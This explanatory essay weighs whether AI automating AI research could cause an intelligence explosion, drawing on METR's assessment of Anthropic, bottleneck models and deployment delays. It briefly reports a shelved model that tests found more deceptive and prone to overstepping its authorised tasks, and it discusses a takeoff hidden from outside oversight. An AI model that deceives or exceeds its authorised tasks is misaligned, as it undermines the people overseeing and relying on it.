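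A shortage of data could make an acceleration in AI progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms. In this case, the feedback loop continues because it needs only those narrow abilities, while the abilities that matter in the wider economy lag behind for lack of data.

Models may also come to learn more from existing text. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that most algorithmic progress was of this kind, so data need not become a bottleneck. In the Epoch AI article, Ho, who led that study, now calls the finding weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

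It is also unclear how much current methods depend on people. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice problems and simulated workplaces they use for reinforcement learning. To the extent that human experts build these, AI progress relies on a fast-growing amount of human work. A self-sustaining acceleration would require AI systems to take over that work, including deciding what counts as a good answer.

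### The months a training run takes

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI researchers required a run that long, training would set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes.

Forethought answers that better algorithms make training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. But a company can use each gain only once. If its training efficiency doubles, it can train an equally capable model in half the time, or a more capable one in the same time.

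On the same chips, a one-month training run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run. Making up the difference takes a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, about a year's progress at the usual estimate of today's pace. Cutting the run to one week takes a 13-fold gain, or a little over two years' progress. A company would need to make this gain only once, and could then train a new generation every month or every week. If AI research were already running at ten times its present speed, even the 13-fold gain would take only about three months. So long training runs seem more likely to delay the start of an explosion than to prevent one.

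Training runs can't be shortened indefinitely, because many of their calculations have to happen one after another. Companies can also improve a model between major runs, with more reinforcement learning or better tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that direct evidence is lacking.

### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. They predict "growth spurts" as a result. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity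 can become at most twice as fast.

Tadepalli builds a model of AI research around this problem. In the model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips carry out many research tasks. AI progress raises both *capability*, the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work each chip does on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements, so the ones that still need people limit total research output.

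Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. The human staff can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the effort going into each of their tasks. Abundant work on the automated tasks also makes up for some of the remaining shortage, by an amount that depends on the elasticity σ between tasks. The most that research can achieve, compared with people working alone, is

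(1 − share automated)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. With half of the tasks automated, research output can grow by a factor of at most 2^2.56, or about 6. With 90% automated, the limit is 10^2.56, or about 370. If the tasks were perfect complements (σ = 0), the limits would be only 2 and 10.

These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to smaller amounts, again with σ at 0.61. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

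| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 207 | 370 |
| 99% | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When half of research tasks are automated, ten times more AI labour hardly speeds up the work, because people can't do their half any faster. When 99% are automated and AI labour is 100 times the human staff, automating the last 1% would add nothing, because there are too few AI researchers to take on the extra work. Lasting acceleration with a fixed number of chips therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

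Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research, in the same way as r. Whenever cumulative research effort doubles, both the AI labour that the chips can supply and the ceiling set by the human tasks have to at least double. For efficiency, this return is Tadepalli's r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, judging by how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks. The horizon doubled every 131 days in the data Tadepalli uses. An estimated 46% of its growth came from better software and the rest from training compute. The resulting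 returns are 3.45, well above 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49% of the simulations, both returns were above 1, producing an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

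Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a forecast, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The capability estimate may also be less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Fitting the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, lowers the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Treating tasks as perfect complements has about the same effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

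Task length may also be the wrong guide to what AI can do. Models that complete checkable tasks longer than a working day are still bad at designing evaluations. If some kinds of judgement cannot be automated however long the time horizon gets, capability will stop rising before AI can do every task.

How much that would matter depends on σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research tasks. Tadepalli took a value of 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation and varied it between 0 and 0.83. If a tenth of research always needed people, the maximum speed-up would be tenfold with perfect complements (σ = 0) and about 370-fold with σ at 0.61. The tenfold limit is just below the twelvefold speed-up needed to fit a year of progress into a month. If only a hundredth of research needed people, the maximum would be a hundredfold even with perfect complements.

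The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. It assumes that AI never fully automates research, although some forecasters expect it to come close within a few years. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient system, so it can't represent an explosion caused by far better choices of research direction.

The largest omission has the opposite effect. In the model, chips only run AI researchers, so experiments and training runs use no compute. Adding a fixed supply of either could only reduce the 49%. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, and researchers need more large experiments to make any progress, an explosion with a fixed number of chips would fail even if capability and efficiency both improved fast enough.

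## Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies already hand much of their research to AI systems, so the feedback loop should be visible in their records, but it is hard to know what to measure. An engineer who produces more code is not necessarily doing more research. Even a real research speed-up might come from one round of better tools, after which progress would slow again unless companies kept adding staff and chips.

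### More code and more research

Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. It reported that its models write a large share of its code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But no company would have paid an engineer for four years to make those fixes, so they aren't worth four years of research.

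Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for research output. If each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A simple example shows why the gain could be so far below eightfold. Suppose research output depends on coding and on everything else, with fixed weights, and coding has a weight of one third. Eight times as much coding multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, or two. The gain is 2.8-fold if the weight is one half and 1.7-fold if it is one quarter.

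### Staff estimates and controlled trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much AI increased their output. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one test of a true fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up altogether in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

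In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. These can differ a lot, since people may use AI to finish low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

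To avoid relying on people's impressions, METR ran a controlled trial in the first half of 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It started another that August with newer tools, but no longer trusts the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed the people whom AI helped most. This recruitment problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

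### Tests of research ability

Anthropic also tests its models directly on research tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

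This task has a fixed goal and a clear score, which suits AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that gains may diminish quickly when AI systems optimise algorithms on their own. They add that, according to companies' own reports on new models, AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but seldom solves complex debugging problems.

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in an experiment on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

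Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Its best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model, although it could see how each session had ended. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that the models have better judgement than its staff, and the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

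Together these tests are good evidence that AI can do more of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the company's models are improving as a result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

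Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

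When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the competitors' scores a worse guide to real ability. The same doubt had arisen about Mythos Preview's apparent leap on Anthropic's index.

Adding unreleased models to the data raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe the data as one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The later internal models make that harder to believe.

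*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

On the 1.9 estimate, Anthropic's pace has risen by 0.9 times its earlier rate. If AI supplies 80% of that increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast. The 1.4 estimate gives a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Both are far below the twelvefold speed-up needed to fit a year of progress into a month.

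Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

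The result carries some weight because it surprised people well placed to predict it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave it 8%. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic got about halfway from the old growth rate to the tripled rate in roughly a year.

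### What the companies have reported

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that its tests of research ability were approaching their limits and that it had become less confident about the risks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

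The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. The company reaches this threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than more compute, is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

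In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

OpenAI has published less evidence about the pace of its research. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth running, but it does not measure how much research they produced.

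Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

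Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace. Its progress would then look steady, even though it would slow down without AI. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI or measure progress, and outsiders can't compare their internal indexes.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

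Overall progress comes partly from growing training compute, which researchers do not control. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress must come from better software, which Cotra estimates would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the figure is about 3.4.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, and either can partly replace the other, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra rounds the software speed-up to between two and three, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, though these reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier polls.

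METR's central estimate, if right, is evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks. When ρ is −1 and the weights are equal, adding labour to a fixed supply of chips can at most double research output. A threefold speed-up in software progress would exceed that limit.

A faster pace of algorithmic progress is harder to sustain than to reach. Suppose r is 1, so that tripling algorithmic efficiency every year requires tripling research effort every year. For algorithms to improve three times as fast, or 27-fold a year, research effort would have to grow 27-fold a year. A new AI model that made every researcher ten times faster and then never improved would therefore cause a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

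Cotra points out that AI systems are improving, so the speed-up of labour should keep growing. A simple extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. That would happen only if each gain in capability added enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, and METR's estimate of the current pace can't show whether it does.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

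Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to estimate the strength of the loop. In their model, AI progress accelerates on its own if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

Research effort here includes compute as well as people and AI systems. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. The gain per point then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

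A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms makes models 6.5 points better. When r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those better models in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold. That works out to the threshold of 15% per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

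To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start, as METR's trial suggested, and a fourfold speed-up by spring 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken almost a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

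The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by less than the speed-up itself, because research also needs compute.

However, the gain per point seems to be rising, which the average does not show. Suppose the first eight points made research only 1.25 times as productive as at the start, and the next eight brought that to four times. The average would still be 9%, but the gain over the later points would be between 14% and 15%, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

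### Why Naam finds a much larger shortfall

Ramez Naam uses the same model but argues that the loop must become five to ten times stronger for progress to accelerate, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it must become less than twice as strong. Both use the same condition for acceleration, so the difference must come from the inputs, mainly the estimate of how much AI has helped research so far. The table shows the effect of changing only that estimate, with r at 1 and the same 16-point rise in the ECI.

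| Total gain in research effort from AI | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 15.5% | already strong enough |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 5.2 |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 7.3 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 9.4 |

The model therefore gives a shortfall of five to ten times if AI has made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. An estimate in that range would have been reasonable in spring 2026, because METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 and people tend to overestimate such gains. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to show that even a generous estimate falls short, so their 9% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

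METR's later assessment makes such a large shortfall harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. If researchers now work ten times as fast, as Cotra suggests, and labour has half the weight in research, total effort has risen about 3.2-fold. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 7% per point, and the loop would have to be a little more than twice as strong. But the models of October 2026 are probably well over 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowers the gain per point. If they are 26 points ahead, the gain is 4.4% per point, and the loop would have to be about three and a half times as strong. These figures are very rough, but they fall between the two estimates.

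The value of r matters just as much. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 7%, and Cunningham and colleagues' 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort is instead growing fivefold a year because companies are running many more agents, and algorithms still improve threefold, r is about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 22%. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and it does not justify much confidence that the loop is far from doing so.

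### Data that could settle the question

AI companies hold nearly all the missing data. Outsiders would need the training compute of models released since 2024 to measure how fast algorithms improve. They would also need to know how much each company spends on researchers, experiments and running AI agents, and how fast each type of spending is growing, to measure research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on AI agents for research, the item that has probably grown fastest.

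The gain in research effort per ECI point is the hardest figure to measure, and the one on which Naam differs most from Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with model capability. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much they achieve.

The trial would work best with models several points apart. If the models were six points apart, teams with the newer one would be about 1.7 times as productive at a gain of 9% per point, and 2.5 times as productive at the 15% threshold. If the models were only one point apart, the gains would be about 9% and 17% respectively, which would be very hard to distinguish with a few dozen teams. Such a trial should also have less trouble finding volunteers than METR did, since every team would still have AI.

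Ho and Whitfill propose a trial that varies the staff and compute each team gets, but such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead. Companies could also survey research managers, which would be cheaper still, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. This would have the same weaknesses as other surveys.

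Publishing existing records would help but might not be enough. METR saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine them.

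## Delays between a capable model and its effects in the world

Even if the loop inside an AI company becomes self-sustaining, someone still has to turn the new models into products, customers have to start using them, and firms may have to reorganise before they gain much. The fourth premise is that these delays would not slow the effects enough for society to adjust.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

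### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to impact into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of the technology, which may require firms, social norms and laws to change.

Products can lag far behind the methods they rely on. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, took a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any person. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Also, much of what firms know is unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately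 in each industry, or even in each firm.

Adoption of generative AI is slower than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

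Electricity took the longest to diffuse. Its productivity benefits hardly showed for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

People have good reason to delay using a model when its mistakes could cause serious harm. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

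Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's impact will be gradual even if progress in methods is "arbitrarily sped up". They think both benefits and harms come mainly from deploying AI, so slow deployment leaves time to respond. They add that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate. Someone could accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still doubt that people will keep it under control.

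In a later work, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) keeps the framework but says that it holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future impacts unlike past ones. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly transform the economy. New medical treatments, for example, often need trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

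Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat such delays as problems to work on, and ask whether drug testing could be made faster. That seems sensible, but because the people who best understand these delays are trying to shorten some of them, society shouldn't count on today's delays as a fixed safety margin.

### Test scores and useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, because the tasks that are easiest to score are seldom the most important. A high mark in a bar exam, for instance, is weak evidence that a model could practise law.

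*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. The agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

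Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Progress on easily scored tests has evidently carried over to at least some paid work.

A rise like this could make adoption quite sudden. Suppose an AI attempt is almost free, checking it costs a tenth as much as hiring a freelancer, and the client hires one whenever the attempt fails. Trying AI first then raises the average cost by 7.5% at a success rate of 2.5%, but cuts it by 31% at a success rate of 41.3%. However, the index covers only the work between finished instructions and a finished product, so it doesn't measure the work of figuring out what the client wants or dealing with later problems.

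AI-written code that passes automated tests may still not be ready to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after criticism, so some of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of revision.

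METR's trials of developer productivity show how easily people misjudge the gains from AI. In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and AI tools slowed them down. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In the follow-up, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR distrusts both.

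Even a large gain in coding speed may not speed up a whole project much. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI made writing and debugging code instantaneous and changed nothing else, projects would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

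Unreliability is another obstacle. A model with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely automate those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it much harder to use unsupervised. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability scores rose by only five to ten percentage points.

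Data from the wider economy are mixed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But by July 2026, according to Todd, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown rapidly to $100 billion, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. That revenue is still less than a thousandth of world output.

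### Narrow and broad capability

The gap between test scores and economic effects could widen if AI progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capability*, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from *broad capability*, the ability to do other economically valuable work, such as running a warehouse or advising a patient. Only narrow capability contributes to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

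Each algorithmic improvement might raise broad capability, but whether broad capability accelerates depends on how much of the improvement carries over. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to A^0.2, so algorithmic progress speeds itself up, while the broad gain from each 1% improvement in algorithms is proportional to A^(−0.3). The growth rate of broad capability is then proportional to A^(0.2−0.3), or A^(−0.1), so it falls as A rises.

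By the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they are improving about four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability is improving only half as fast as it was then. Progress would therefore look like a runaway inside the company, even while an economist studying its products' effects saw a slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. They also admit that the distinction between narrow and broad is too simple, because a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would quickly broaden its progress.

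AI research is also only partly a narrow task. Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. If the most valuable research requires the kind of judgement that reviewers found missing, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will need some broad capability, and an acceleration based only on narrow capabilities would fade.

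### Electricity, chips and money

Companies also need electricity and equipment that better software can't supply at once. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 in 2025, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. Slow grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that assembles processors and memory into a working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.

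These figures are hard to reconcile with the recent growth in computing power. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large after five years. If AI used only a tenth of data centres' electricity in 2025, the projected increase would raise its consumption about ninefold by 2030, so each unit of electricity would have to support more than 40 times as much computing. Unless chips improve that much or the projection is far too low, computing power will have to grow more slowly.

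Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion.

AI companies could run short of money before they run short of electricity. Investors fund much of their spending, and that funding depends on what investors expect. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

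Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centres, but existing ones can keep running. A long slump would therefore slow AI progress mainly over the following years, as companies ordered fewer chips. It would do much less to slow a software intelligence explosion already under way on a company's own chips.

### Releases held back on safety grounds

A company may also finish a model and decide not to release it. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the following month.

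Future delays may be longer. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but AI development could continue at full speed if the company kept using the model for research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

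### A takeoff without customers

The main weakness in the argument that friction will delay a model's effects is that a company can use the model privately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in a relatively isolated laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress depends on feedback from real-world use. For AI research, the first scenario is quite plausible. An AI company improving its own research tools doesn't need regulatory approval or a sales campaign, and it knows its own workflows better than any outside supplier could.

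Electricity took decades to change factories, but AI companies have adopted AI much faster. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Outsiders might not notice a takeoff that happened this way, because customers, economists and most governments would still be looking at older models. Suppose a company's public models trail its internal ones by three months. At the recent pace of about 17 ECI points a year, the internal models are about four points ahead. If progress inside the company became twelve times as fast, the same delay would produce a gap of about 50 points, well over the 31 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

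Slow adoption could hide a takeoff without preventing it. The delay would give society extra time to respond only if someone outside the AI company knew what was happening, and Chan and colleagues warn that current reporting rules do not ensure this. The eventual effects could also be more sudden, because several years' worth of new abilities might reach the public in one release.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan later added that a company might claim to have achieved it after automating the search for better settings, which would be far less than replacing the creativity of researchers worldwide. That is a good reason to distrust such announcements,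 but it does not show that the stronger kind of self-improvement depends on customers adopting the technology.

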